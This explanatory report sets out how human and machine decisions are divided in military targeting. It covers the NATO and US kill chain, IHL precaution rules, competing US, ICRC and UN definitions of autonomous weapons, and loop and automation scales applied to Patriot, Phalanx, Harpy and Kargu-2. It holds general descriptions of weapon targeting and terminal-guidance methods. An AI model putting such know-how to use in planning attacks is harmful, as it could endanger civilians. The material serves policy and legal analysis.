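# How people and machines share targeting decisions in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

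## How a target is found, approved and attacked

A semi-autonomous weapon, once a person activates it, is designed to attack only the targets or specific target groups that a person has selected. An autonomous weapon, once active, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many armed forces also use decision support systems, software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions while people formally decide. Each of these takes over part of what the military calls targeting, a job that staffs used to do by hand and largely still do.

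The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the manual for US forces, defines targeting as selecting and prioritising targets and matching a suitable response to them. Firing a weapon is a small part of this process. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes the six-phase cycle that NATO forces follow, based on exercises, courses and conversations with more than fifty practitioners. A commander first sets objectives. Staff then study the enemy and list targets, and next match weapons to those targets and estimate the harm to civilians. The commander approves the list and assigns each target to a unit. Weapons are fired only in the fifth phase, when the unit plans and carries out the attack. Analysts then assess the result. Ekelhof roughly estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90 percent of the work.

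Targeting doctrine describes how the work should be done. The US services restrict distribution of *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), the detailed handbook from their Air Land Sea Application Center, so public knowledge comes from general manuals and what practitioners choose to disclose.

### The six steps

In the fifth phase, the attack follows six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, gives "kill chain" as the colloquial name for this sequence.

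**Find.** Intelligence staff and the crews who operate drones, aircraft and other sensors search for targets. They watch areas where earlier study suggests an enemy may appear, and commanders tell them beforehand which kinds of target matter most. A promising detection becomes an "emerging target", which the staff then sort. It may match a target already on the list, be new and urgent, or be new but able to wait for slower planning. If it is not a target, they discard it or add it to the no-strike list, the register of places and things that forces must not attack. If they cannot tell, the search continues. The step produces a potential target.

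**Fix.** Analysts must now establish what the possible target is and exactly where it is. They point more sensors at it, which can mean taking a drone away from another task, and compare what the different sources show. They then pass on a location precise enough for a weapon, an estimate of how long the target will stay exposed, and a positive identification, which is the military standard of certainty that an object or person is a lawful target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list visual recognition, electronic signals and identification transponders among the ways to make a positive identification. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), holds that identification belongs in this step only for targets that turn up during an operation, which implies that it comes earlier for pre-planned targets.

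**Track.** Sensor operators keep the target in view, plot its movement and update the estimate of the time left. If they lose it, the team goes back to fixing it and perhaps to finding it again. Analysts can also use recorded data to trace a target back to the base camp it came from.

The **target** step contains the decision to attack. Operations staff, targeting specialists and a legal adviser check the target against the commander's objectives, the law of war, the no-strike list and the rules of engagement, which are the directives on when and how forces may fight. They also choose a weapon and how to deliver it, and estimate collateral damage, the incidental harm to civilians and civilian property. A commander, or an officer with delegated authority, then approves or refuses the attack. The U.S. Air Force warns that this can be the longest of the six steps because there are so many requirements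 to satisfy. Under the US manual, a casualty estimate informs the decision but doesn't settle it alone, and a case that exceeds set limits goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the president.

**Engage.** The order goes to the pilot, drone crew or other weapon operator, who must receive and understand it. The controlling staff monitor the attack and keep checking the target's identification until the attack is over, since a change on the ground may alter the decision.

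**Assess.** Analysts look at the target again, confirm where the weapon landed and make a first estimate of the damage. They report the result and may recommend a second strike. Civilian harm is harder to see than a destroyed building. Ekelhof points out that confirming it after an air attack may require people on the ground, so a count of errors based on aerial footage alone is likely to miss some.

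In practice the steps overlap. An armed drone can carry out the first five and also make the initial assessment. According to the US manual, coordination and approval may then be much shorter. The steps stay in the same order, but fewer people may review the planned attack before the drone releases its weapon.

### Deliberate and dynamic targets

Staff prepare and approve deliberate targets in advance. Forces find and attack dynamic targets during an operation, too late for the normal planning cycle. In US air operations, that cycle usually begins 72 to 96 hours ahead and ends in a daily order that assigns aircraft to targets. A dynamic attack may have to go through all the steps in minutes.

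The U.S. Air Force insists that deliberate and dynamic targeting differ only in timing, and warns against equating deliberate with fixed targets and dynamic with moving ones. Staff can plan an attack on a vehicle days ahead if they know enough about its movements. They can also watch a building that becomes a target only when a particular person or piece of equipment arrives, and keep a mission ready for that moment. On the day of the planned attack, staff still take deliberate targets through the six steps, and confirm, change or cancel their earlier decisions.

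Once the commander has approved a planned mission, the crew flying it normally holds the authority to attack, within its orders. Against a dynamic target, the crew may first need clearance from a controller on the ground or in another aircraft. When an attack is rushed, staff have less time to consider fuse settings or the direction of attack, may have to use whatever munition is already in the air, and coordinate less with other units. Air Force doctrine lists friendly fire, harm to non-combatants and collateral damage among the risks that a commander has to weigh against losing the target.

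More people work on a deliberate target. In the NATO procedure Ekelhof describes, analysts study how the enemy's forces and installations depend on one another, which can take months. Others vet each proposed target by checking whether the intelligence about it is correct. Staff then validate it, asking whether attacking it would serve the objectives and comply with the law. Targets that pass both checks go to a coordination board, where legal, political and military advisers brief the commander, who approves a target, rejects it, or suspends it if, for instance, the intelligence is insufficient.

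One such target was a former Iraqi army depot in the country's western desert, which aircraft from seven countries attacked on 31 October 2016. The targeting officer of a small US Marine task force described the case in War on the Rocks' *Targeting the Islamic State*. Intelligence reports indicated that the Islamic State was making and storing weapons at the depot. The site covered more than 45 square kilometres and held over a hundred large bunkers, so the officer had to work out which ones the group used.

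That took several months, and most of the labour went into drone video. A pilot circled a drone over one small part of the site while an analyst sitting alongside noted any activity. At least two people had watched the footage before the officer did. The officer received a daily summary, watched the footage at the times the analyst had marked, and pasted still images into a PowerPoint file. These images went into the target package, the file of evidence others would use to judge the case. The officer then took the package through approval and strike coordination. The attacking force, which included British Tornados and four French Rafales, launched Storm Shadow cruise missiles at 14 bunkers and bombed the remaining bunkers and buildings.

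The officer uses this story to argue for more military investment in AI, including Project Maven, a US programme that uses software to sift such footage. That gives the officer a reason to emphasise the tedium, but the account is specific about who did what. The bunkers were exceptionally large and needed exceptionally long preparation, but the same basic method was used for all 60 deliberate strikes the officer handled in a ten-month deployment. The task force probably prepared files on as many other compounds that it never struck.

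### What the law asks before an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, determines which questions such a file has to cover. Its main written source is *Additional Protocol I* (1977), cited here in the edition of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). By June 2025, 175 states had ratified it, according to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. The United States and Iran have signed without ratifying, and Israel has not signed. All three still have a duty to take precautions, which Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation with a legal programme, traces to customary law (rules that bind states without a treaty) as well as to the protocol.

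Article 48 requires the parties to distinguish civilians and civilian objects from military ones. Queguiner, writing on precautions in attack, calls this the basic rule. The articles that follow apply this rule to particular attacks.

Under article 52, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it would offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object's status can therefore change. Destroying a bunker that held rockets in August may offer no advantage in October if the enemy has emptied and abandoned it. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities.

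Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. Article 52 has a narrower presumption for objects, covering only those that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether such an object is in military use, the attacker must presume that it is not.

*How much civilian harm is to be expected?* Articles 51 and 57 forbid an attack if the expected incidental harm would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The comparison is based on what the attacker expects before the strike. The treaty gives no ratio of civilian deaths to military gain, so somebody has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

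Article 57 requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. If several targets would bring a similar military advantage, they must pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. They must give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. If it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the civilian harm would be excessive, someone must cancel or suspend the attack. "Feasible" is open to interpretation, and Queguiner says these rules were drafted flexibly because mistakes and misjudgements are inevitable in war.

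These questions can come up again after approval, when there is very little time to answer them. The targeting officer in War on the Rocks describes another deliberate strike, on an adobe house and shed beside the Euphrates that the Islamic State was reportedly using to stage weapons. Higher headquarters approved it on condition that somebody watch the place beforehand, because civilians used the road in front. As two aircraft were about to begin their final approach, four men walked into the drone camera's view and entered the house. A liaison officer telephoned to ask whether they were armed and whether the target was still valid. The targeting officer had seen them for a few seconds on a poor picture and could not tell whether they were armed. But there was extensive reporting on the house, and the men's behaviour fitted what the task force had seen there before, so the officer assessed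 them as affiliated with the Islamic State. The strike went ahead a few minutes later. The officer has since written of not being certain that the men were fighters.

The Protocol treats the house and the men separately. The house could be a military objective even if all four men were civilians, and the decision would then depend on whether their expected deaths were excessive. But the officer based the assessment of the men largely on what the task force knew about the building.

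People made all of these judgements, relying mainly on a drone camera on the day. When software or a weapon takes over part of the work, the same strike raises three questions. Who or what makes each decision, from the first detection to the release of the weapon? How often does the system identify the target correctly, and how often does the weapon land in the right place? What can the person who decides know about the target with the time, sensors and software available?

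## What separates semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons

Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons differ in one part of the kill chain, the choice of target. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous if a person chose what it would hit, even if software searches for the target, tracks it and steers the weapon into it. What counts as choosing is hard to define, because a commander can order an attack on one ship, on a particular column of tanks, or on any tank in a valley, and somewhere along that range the weapon starts to choose the target.

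### The American definitions

The United States issued the world's first policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to War on the Rocks' *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), written by a former official of the Pentagon office that later revised the policy. The revised version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is better known as Directive 3000.09.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Switching the weapon on therefore does not count as intervening. "Can" refers to an ability, so a weapon that an operator is watching and could stop is still autonomous. The directive's glossary defines "target selection" as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for attack. An operator is always a person, as the lawyer Aurel Sari points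 out in a working paper on the duty to verify targets, Sari (2026). Adding a second program to approve targets chosen by the first would therefore not make the weapon semi-autonomous.

The key phrases in the definition of semi-autonomous weapons are "intended to only engage" and "specific target groups". The glossary defines a specific target group as a discrete one, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft or formation of tanks. A general class of targets does not qualify, and neither does a specific model of tank or aircraft. As long as the operator decides what to attack, the weapon itself may find and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target at the end.

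The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what the weapon can do, while that of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on what people intend it to do. A missile that can choose its own targets, but is meant only for targets a person has chosen, therefore fits both. US officials settle such cases by how people will use the weapon. *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), a US statement to a UN expert group, gives the example of a missile that can recognise and attack enemy tanks. If an operator identifies one tank and fires at it, the missile is semi-autonomous. If the operator sends the same missile to circle over an area and attack whatever tanks it finds, it is autonomous. A companion statement, *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), describes the autonomous case as one in which the operator "has not expressly intended to strike a specific target or group of targets" when activating the weapon.

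The label affects how a weapon gets approved. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews, as are some operator-supervised defences against incoming attacks. The former official in War on the Rocks describes the reviews as a simple checklist of existing rules and stresses that the directive does not prohibit any autonomous weapons. Even so, a programme office has some reason to prefer the semi-autonomous label, since it avoids both reviews.

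Some exclusions reflect policy more than logic. The directive does not apply to mines, even though no one chooses the particular vehicle or person that sets one off. It also excludes cyber tools, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand.

The wording may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump required an updated directive to account for AI's evolving capabilities, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). The update was due within 90 days, with yearly reviews to follow, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the definitions and keeping the framework. It objects to the interchangeable use of "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous"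 for any weapon that lacks constant human control.

### The Red Cross and United Nations definitions

The ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. After a person activates such a weapon, it strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised description, which the ICRC calls a target profile. The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. Unlike the US definitions, this one refers to time and place. It does not mention what the weapon's makers or users intend.

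The UN text comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which discusses lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), an arms treaty. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 of the report describes these weapons. States avoided calling the description a definition, and the chair called it a "working characterization".

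The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the group's June 2026 draft, which describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons combined with "functionally integrated" technology. Together, the parts can identify a target, choose it and attack it while the person operating the system does not intervene. The sensor, software and warhead could therefore sit on different machines and still form one weapon system. The group kept revising this description, in paragraph 25, into its last week. UNODA, the UN disarmament office, lists a paper of the chair's suggestions on that paragraph alone, dated 31 August, and a revised draft report dated 3 September.

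Shortly before adoption, the chair explained that the group understood the words "is capable of" in the paragraph to govern the whole characterisation, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. Delegations had proposed making the characterisation depend on the purpose a system was designed for, or on its primary function, but the group did not adopt those proposals. A manufacturer therefore cannot take a weapon out of the category by declaring that it was meant for targets a person has selected. The US directive gives such intentions much more weight.

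The word "lethal" restricts the category less than it appears to. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) already covered systems that people can use merely to injure someone or damage an object. According to a United Nations transcript, one delegation still wanted to delete the word because IHL also protects people from injury and protects objects. If the word stayed, the delegation supported a clarification proposed by the ICRC.

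Part of the disagreement over wording is about the rules that might follow. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that many delegations argued for a broad characterisation during the September 2025 session. They pointed out that a weapon inside the category would not automatically be illegal, because a separate section would set out the prohibitions. A state that expects bans to follow has a reason to keep its own weapons outside the category. Türkiye was ready to join the consensus in 2026 but recorded its view that paragraph 25 is descriptive and that the text creates no new legal obligations.

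### Must the system identify the target too?

The US directive counts a weapon as autonomous only if it can "select and engage" targets. The GGE's drafts add "identify". Identifying and selecting are separate tasks in the targeting process. Identification is part of the fix step, while selection means deciding which object to attack.

Suppose an analyst studies a video feed and marks ten vehicles as enemy armour, and a munition then selects among the ten and attacks. If the characterisation covers only systems that perform all three tasks of identifying, selecting and attacking targets, someone could argue that it excludes this munition because a person did the identifying. The delegation that objected to "lethal" also raised this problem, siding with Ireland, Brazil, Mexico and Switzerland. It wanted to prevent the text from excluding systems whose users only identify targets while the machine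 selects and attacks them.

The US glossary largely avoids the problem by defining selection as identification for engagement, which makes selecting a kind of identifying. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of the US Congress, also blurs the two verbs. It describes lethal autonomous weapons as independently identifying a target and attacking it, using "identify" where the directive uses "select". The Lieber Institute post treats the capacity to select as the core of the definition. The extra verb could still help to exclude mines and similar devices that react to contact and identify nothing.

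Two parts of the chair's explanation narrow the possible loophole. First, under the capability test, a munition that can identify vehicles stays in the category even if an analyst identified them that day. Second, if the analyst's commander has decided to destroy those ten vehicles, people have already determined a specific group, so the case falls outside the characterisation for a different reason. The loophole is then limited to a fairly narrow set of cases, in which people have identified the objects but not decided which to attack, and the weapon can choose among them but cannot recognise them unaided.

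### Is naming a class the same as selecting a target?

Anyone who launches a weapon against "enemy tanks" has chosen a type of target. If that choice were enough to make a weapon semi-autonomous, hardly any weapon would count as autonomous, because somebody always tells it what to look for. The December 2025 draft addressed this by stating that a system still fits the characterisation of an autonomous weapon even if an operator sets the parameters of the target.

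The final negotiations focused on the phrase "specific group of targets". Nigeria was among the delegations that supported adding "specific", according to a United Nations transcript. Another United Nations transcript records the chair's closing explanation that the phrase covers only a group that the attackers, whether planners, commanders or operators, have chosen themselves, such as a particular formation. It does not cover a category or class "within which the system itself determines which objects to identify, select and engage", so a weapon that chooses targets within a class stays within the characterisation.

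The chair and the Pentagon agree closely on this point, and both use a formation as an example. They distinguish between targeting a description and targeting a set of specific objects. When the target is a description, the person launching the weapon does not know how many objects will match it, or which ones.

Geography makes the line harder to apply. In another hypothetical case, a drone crew sees eight tanks in a small valley and nothing else. An order to destroy those eight applies to a specific group and an order to destroy any tank in the valley applies to a class, but at that moment both cover the same vehicles. Under the second order, the weapon could also attack a ninth tank that drives in later, or a farmer's tractor that the software mistakes for a tank. The longer a weapon waits and the larger its search area, the less anyone can predict what it will hit from an order based on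 what the crew saw at launch.

That gives some support to a proposal made during the talks. At one stage the text excluded a weapon only if people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement. According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected that the essential question was who determines the target, and argued that people who have picked a specific target have already made the critical judgement. This argument is persuasive for a missile that arrives within a minute, but weaker for a munition that strikes a chosen building six hours later, because by then the building's military use may have ended and civilians may have walked in. IHL requires an attacker to judge the circumstances of an attack as well as its object, and in this case the person would have chosen only the object.

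### The definitions applied to five cases

The table shows who usually decides which target to attack, where and when, and the classification that follows from the US directive.

| Case | Identity | Place | Time | US classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at one ship | Crew | Crew; the missile corrects for movement | Crew, at launch | Semi-autonomous |
| Drone that flies the last stretch alone | Pilot | Pilot; the drone follows a moving target | Pilot, when committing to the attack | Semi-autonomous |
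| Harpy searching for radars | Crew sets the class; the munition picks the radar | Crew sets the area; the munition finds the spot | Munition, after it detects a radar | Autonomous |
| Kargu-2 in Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Depends on how the crew used it |
| Software that proposes targets | Person who approves | Person who approves | Person who approves | Not a weapon system by itself |

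When a crew selects a ship and fires a homing missile at it, the missile may fly most of the way before its seeker, the sensor in its nose, switches on and searches for a target. The Department of Defense counts such "fire and forget" munitions as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that only the selected target is in the seeker's field of search when it switches on. The crew thus directs the missile to the selected ship indirectly, by choosing where and when to fire. If a freighter has moved into the field of search, the missile may home in on it instead. Under the department's directive, this would be an unintended engagement, but the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous.

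The UN characterisation is less clear about a missile that could also hunt for ships by itself. The missile belongs in the category under the capability test, but the crew determined a specific target, which points towards exclusion. The chair explained only that delegates should read the two sentences of the relevant subparagraph "together and consistently". States could fairly disagree about what this means for a weapon with two modes.

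Drones that fly the last stretch alone became attractive in the war in Ukraine because electronic warfare can cut the link to the remote pilot, as the former official notes in War on the Rocks. The link also tends to fail just before impact, as the drone drops low behind trees or buildings.

In a typical design, the pilot flies by video, finds a vehicle and places a marker over it on the screen. Software stores the appearance of the marked area. In each new video frame, it looks for the best match near the last known position and steers to correct any shift from where the match should be in the picture. By repeating this many times a second, the drone closes in on the vehicle. The tracking and steering run on board and need no radio link.

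The directive lists "terminal guidance to home in on selected targets" among the functions of semi-autonomous weapons. These drones clearly fit that description, since the pilot chose the target and committed to the attack within seconds of impact. However, the tracker can slip to a similar vehicle nearby, especially through smoke, and once the link is gone the pilot can neither see this nor call off the attack. The drone would also count as autonomous if the crew sent it beyond radio range to look for anything resembling a tank, even though its camera and computer might be much the same.

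**Harpy** is a decades-old Israeli munition that searches for air-defence radars. Before launch, the crew programs a search area and the kinds of radar signal to look for. The munition circles there, compares the emissions it receives with the stored ones, and dives into a radar that matches. The crew may not know that this particular radar exists. Used in this way, Harpy meets the US, ICRC and UN descriptions of an autonomous weapon, because the crew specifies only a type of radar and the munition selects the individual target.

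Military air-defence radars are favourable targets for such a weapon because few civilian objects emit similar signals. But a matching signal does not show whether civilians are near the antenna, so someone has to judge the likely harm to civilians across the whole search area before launch.

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with rotors and an explosive charge. In 2021, the UN panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Libya reported that drones and lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating forces there the year before. The panel wrote that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data connection to their operators. Many news outlets took this to mean that a machine had hunted and killed people on its own for the first time.

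The panel did not show that. Its account groups several weapons together and does not trace any particular death to a target that a Kargu-2 had chosen. A drone can also attack without a data connection when it is only finishing a run that a pilot began, although the panel's phrase "fire, forget and find" suggests that the drone did more than this. The manufacturer has said that the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator gives the command. The UN's capability test would depend on what the drone's software was able to do. Classifying its use in Libya under US practice would require knowing what the crews had told it to attack, and the panel published no mission records that settle this.

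None of these classifications depends on machine learning, the method by which software acquires its rules from examples. Harpy is autonomous although it can match radar signals against a stored list with conventional programming, and a last-stretch drone is semi-autonomous even if it tracks its target with a trained neural network. The US directive sets extra requirements for "systems incorporating AI capabilities", which implies that other systems lack them. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quotes a defence official as saying that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities". Machine learning does widen the range of classes that a weapon can search for. A weapon can detect a radar by its transmissions, but it has to recognise a parked truck from its appearance.

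**Software that proposes targets** does not fire weapons. The US directive applies only to weapon systems, and the 2020 US statement on *Agenda item 5(a)* lists using technology "to inform decision-making" separately from weapons that select their own targets. If a person approves each proposal, that person has formally decided the target's identity and the attack's place and time, even if the software found the target and suggested all three.

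CSIS argues that this leaves out the more important part of the technology. It considers software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike to be a weapon system itself, whichever drone or missile delivers the explosive. The UN wording allows this interpretation, because "functionally integrated" components need not be inside the munition. If the software sent its decisions straight to a battery of launchers with no person in between, the software and launchers together would meet the UN characterisation.

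A weapon is not classed as autonomous if a person approves its targets. But the definitions depend only on whether someone selected the target, and they set no minimum for what that person must have seen or understood. An officer who studied a building for weeks and one who approved it from a line on a screen after a few seconds have both selected it under these definitions.

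## Human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Military officials usually say that there is a "human in the loop" if an officer has to approve an attack, even in a few seconds. The phrase comes from control engineering. A thermostat, for example, works in a loop: it measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. In a weapon, the loop runs from detecting a target to firing at it and checking the result. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, an argument for human control of military AI, quotes the engineer Thomas Sheridan's brief history of automation, which runs from the machines of the industrial revolution, which had no feedback, through simple feedback like a thermostat's, to neural networks.

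A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack until that person approves the attack. A person on the loop can only stop an attack, which otherwise goes ahead. A person out of the loop, or "off the loop", can neither approve nor stop an attack once the system is active. The difference between the first two matters most when an operator hesitates or is looking at another screen, because the weapon will then fire if the operator is on the loop but not if the operator is in it.

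Definitions of autonomy differ on which of these positions count as autonomous. The US directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes those with a human on the loop, whereas Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, applies the term to systems off the loop. An air-defence battery that fires unless its crew objects is therefore autonomous under the US definition, but Bode would describe it as having humans on the loop.

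People also disagree about what being in the loop requires. The Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* describes humans in the loop as taking part at every stage, with the system needing their input each time. On a strict reading, a system whose radar finds and classifies aircraft by itself would not have a human in the loop, even if it could never fire without approval. The centre notes that the phrase "in the loop" suggests a clear degree of human control. It adds a position "over the loop" for someone with strategic oversight but no detailed control.

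One set of definitions that DiNapoli quotes describes out-of-the-loop weapons as robots "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction". A machine keeps that capability however its crew uses it, but whether the crew is in, on or out of the loop may depend on a switch setting, which may change several times a day.

### Grading the functions separately

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a finer description, dividing the work that people and machines share into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. In air defence, a radar gathers information, and analysis means working out whether a blip is a missile or an airliner. A person or a machine then decides whether to fire, and the action is launching and guiding the interceptor.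 Each function is graded separately, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The model rates decisions on a ten-step scale. At step 1 the computer gives no help. It lists all the options at step 2, narrows them to a few at step 3 and recommends one at step 4. At step 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at step 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. From step 7 the computer acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterwards at step 7, only when asked at step 8, and only if it decides to at step 9. At step 10 it decides and acts without involving the person.

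The loop positions cover only the decision column of this model. A human in the loop corresponds to steps 1 to 5, a human on the loop to step 6, and a human out of the loop roughly to the remaining steps. The positions don't specify whether people or machines gathered and analysed the information behind the decision. Engineers who apply the model to the command of several uncrewed vehicles advise automating information gathering and analysis heavily, but automating decisions only moderately unless that automation is perfectly reliable. A command post that followed this advice would have a human in the loop, but that person would be relying on information that machines had already gathered and interpreted.

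Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted this kind of scale to weapons. Sharkey chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics who want limits on autonomous weapons, and the scale comes with a verdict on each level:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. This is the ideal.
2. A program lists targets and a person chooses among them. This could be acceptable if the person really deliberates.
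3. A program selects a target and a person must approve it. Unacceptable.
4. A program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack. Unacceptable.
5. A program selects a target and attacks it without human involvement. Unacceptable.

Levels 1 to 3 all put a human in the loop, but Sharkey rejects one of them, which many officials would offer as a safeguard, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Sharkey relies on an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings in which operators supervising Tomahawk missiles made less accurate decisions when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

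Sharkey's objection to level 3, in which a person approves or rejects a target the machine has chosen, seems too sweeping. Sharkey allows level 2, in which the person chooses from a list of targets, if there is time to deliberate, but an officer with an hour to study one proposed target could deliberate too. Sharkey also warns that people may simply take the top entry on a ranked list, which makes level 2 work much like level 3. Time and information seem to matter more than the number of targets the machine presents.

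Sharkey's case against level 4 is stronger, because it does not depend entirely on how well operators perform. Under a veto arrangement, an operator who is in doubt and does nothing allows the attack. Sharkey argues that this undermines the law's presumptions in favour of civilians. The argument is strongest where civilians may be present, and weaker for a ship shooting at a missile over open sea.

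Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) use nearly the same five levels but describe level 4 as a supervisor who can override the program's choices and abort the attack. They drop the time limit, so a supervisor with ten minutes and one with two seconds would both fit. They propose setting the required level for each use of a weapon, based on where it will operate and what it will do there, rather than giving the weapon one permanent label.

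### Drones, Patriot and Phalanx on the two scales

The table applies both scales to four arrangements and lists the two modes of the Patriot air-defence system separately. Sharkey uses Patriot as an example of the dangers of a fast veto. The other placements are interpretations, since neither scale includes grades for these systems. "Step" refers to the ten-step scale for decisions.

| Arrangement | Gathering | Analysis | Decision | Action | Sharkey's level | Loop position |
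|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted drone | Low: crew points the camera | Low: crew and analysts interpret | Low: step 1 | Medium: crew releases a guided weapon | 1, if the crew has time to deliberate | In |
| Patriot, semi-automatic | High | High; people add outside information | Medium: step 5 | High | 3 | In |
| Patriot, automatic | High | High; people add outside information | High: step 6 | High | 4 | On |
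| Phalanx, automatic | High | High | High: step 6 or 7 | High | 4 or 5 | On or out |
| One operator, many drones | High | Medium to high | Steps 3 to 6, depending on settings | High | 2 to 4 | In or on |

The drone and the Patriot in semi-automatic mode both have a human in the loop, but they divide every function differently between human and machine. The two Patriot modes differ only in how the decision to fire is made, since the same radar finds the object and the same software classifies it in both. Switching to semi-automatic mode therefore gives the operator a say over firing but no better information about what is out there.

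**Patriot** is a US Army system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes more than 35 years of experience with it as an engineering psychologist. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the engagement. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops the engagement. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

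Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computer controlled most of the battle. Patriot works in lower airspace, where friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar tracks are common. Hawley considers its software too "brittle" for that setting, meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or unclear situations. The automatic mode is also mostly all or nothing, giving operators few points to influence the system's choices.

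When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance against using automatic mode. The Army later adapted the system to defend against short-range ballistic missiles, and this new mission moved operators from in the loop to on the loop. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because these engagements were too fast and complex for an operator to take part directly.

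A Patriot battery's mode setting does not by itself determine who decides to fire. At one point during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders left batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that they could take a second look before anything fired. An order to bring the launchers to ready then worked as approval to fire, even if the person giving it did not intend that. Later that year the US Air Force took over the authority to approve Patriot shots, including those in self-defence, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. The person in the loop could therefore be at another headquarters while the battery's crew was at the controls and able to fire. Units often had too little time to obtain approval to fire at ballistic missiles.

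Training can also change how much control people have in practice. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do as well as reducing their work. A Patriot operator in automatic mode has to stay alert through long periods when nothing happens, then understand a developing situation well enough to interrupt it. Hawley doubts that people can do this reliably, and calls an automated system with a poorly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". Such a crew is formally on the loop, but if nobody in it knows when to intervene, the system operates much as it would without them.

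Many other air-defence systems have a similar pair of modes. Drone Wars UK's *Meaning-less human control* (2021) explains that operators typically manage targeting and authorise each launch in manual mode, while in automatic mode the system can sense targets and fire on them. Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (2021) lists the automated and autonomous features of 28 such systems.

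**Aegis** is the US Navy's combat system for warships. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists it with Patriot and Phalanx among the systems that can, under defined conditions, attack without a person pulling the trigger for each shot. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita characterise the Army's approach to Patriot as biased towards the system and the Navy's approach to Aegis as biased towards the human. They attribute such differences to doctrine, training and certification. Crews can therefore exercise control quite differently even when their weapons have similar technical abilities.

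**Phalanx** is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship at short range against missiles that have got past its other defences. Watts notes in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the UK Parliament that the version on British naval vessels can reportedly track up to six targets at once. In automatic mode it detects, tracks and engages incoming missiles without immediate human supervision. Whether the crew is on the loop or out of it depends largely on how much time they have to intervene. If a gun can open fire only when a missile is 1.5 kilometres away, and the missile flies at 300 metres per second (both numbers are invented), the engagement lasts five seconds. A stop button would then be of little use when a single missile is attacking, though the crew could still use it to end a mistaken engagement or stop the gun turning to another target.

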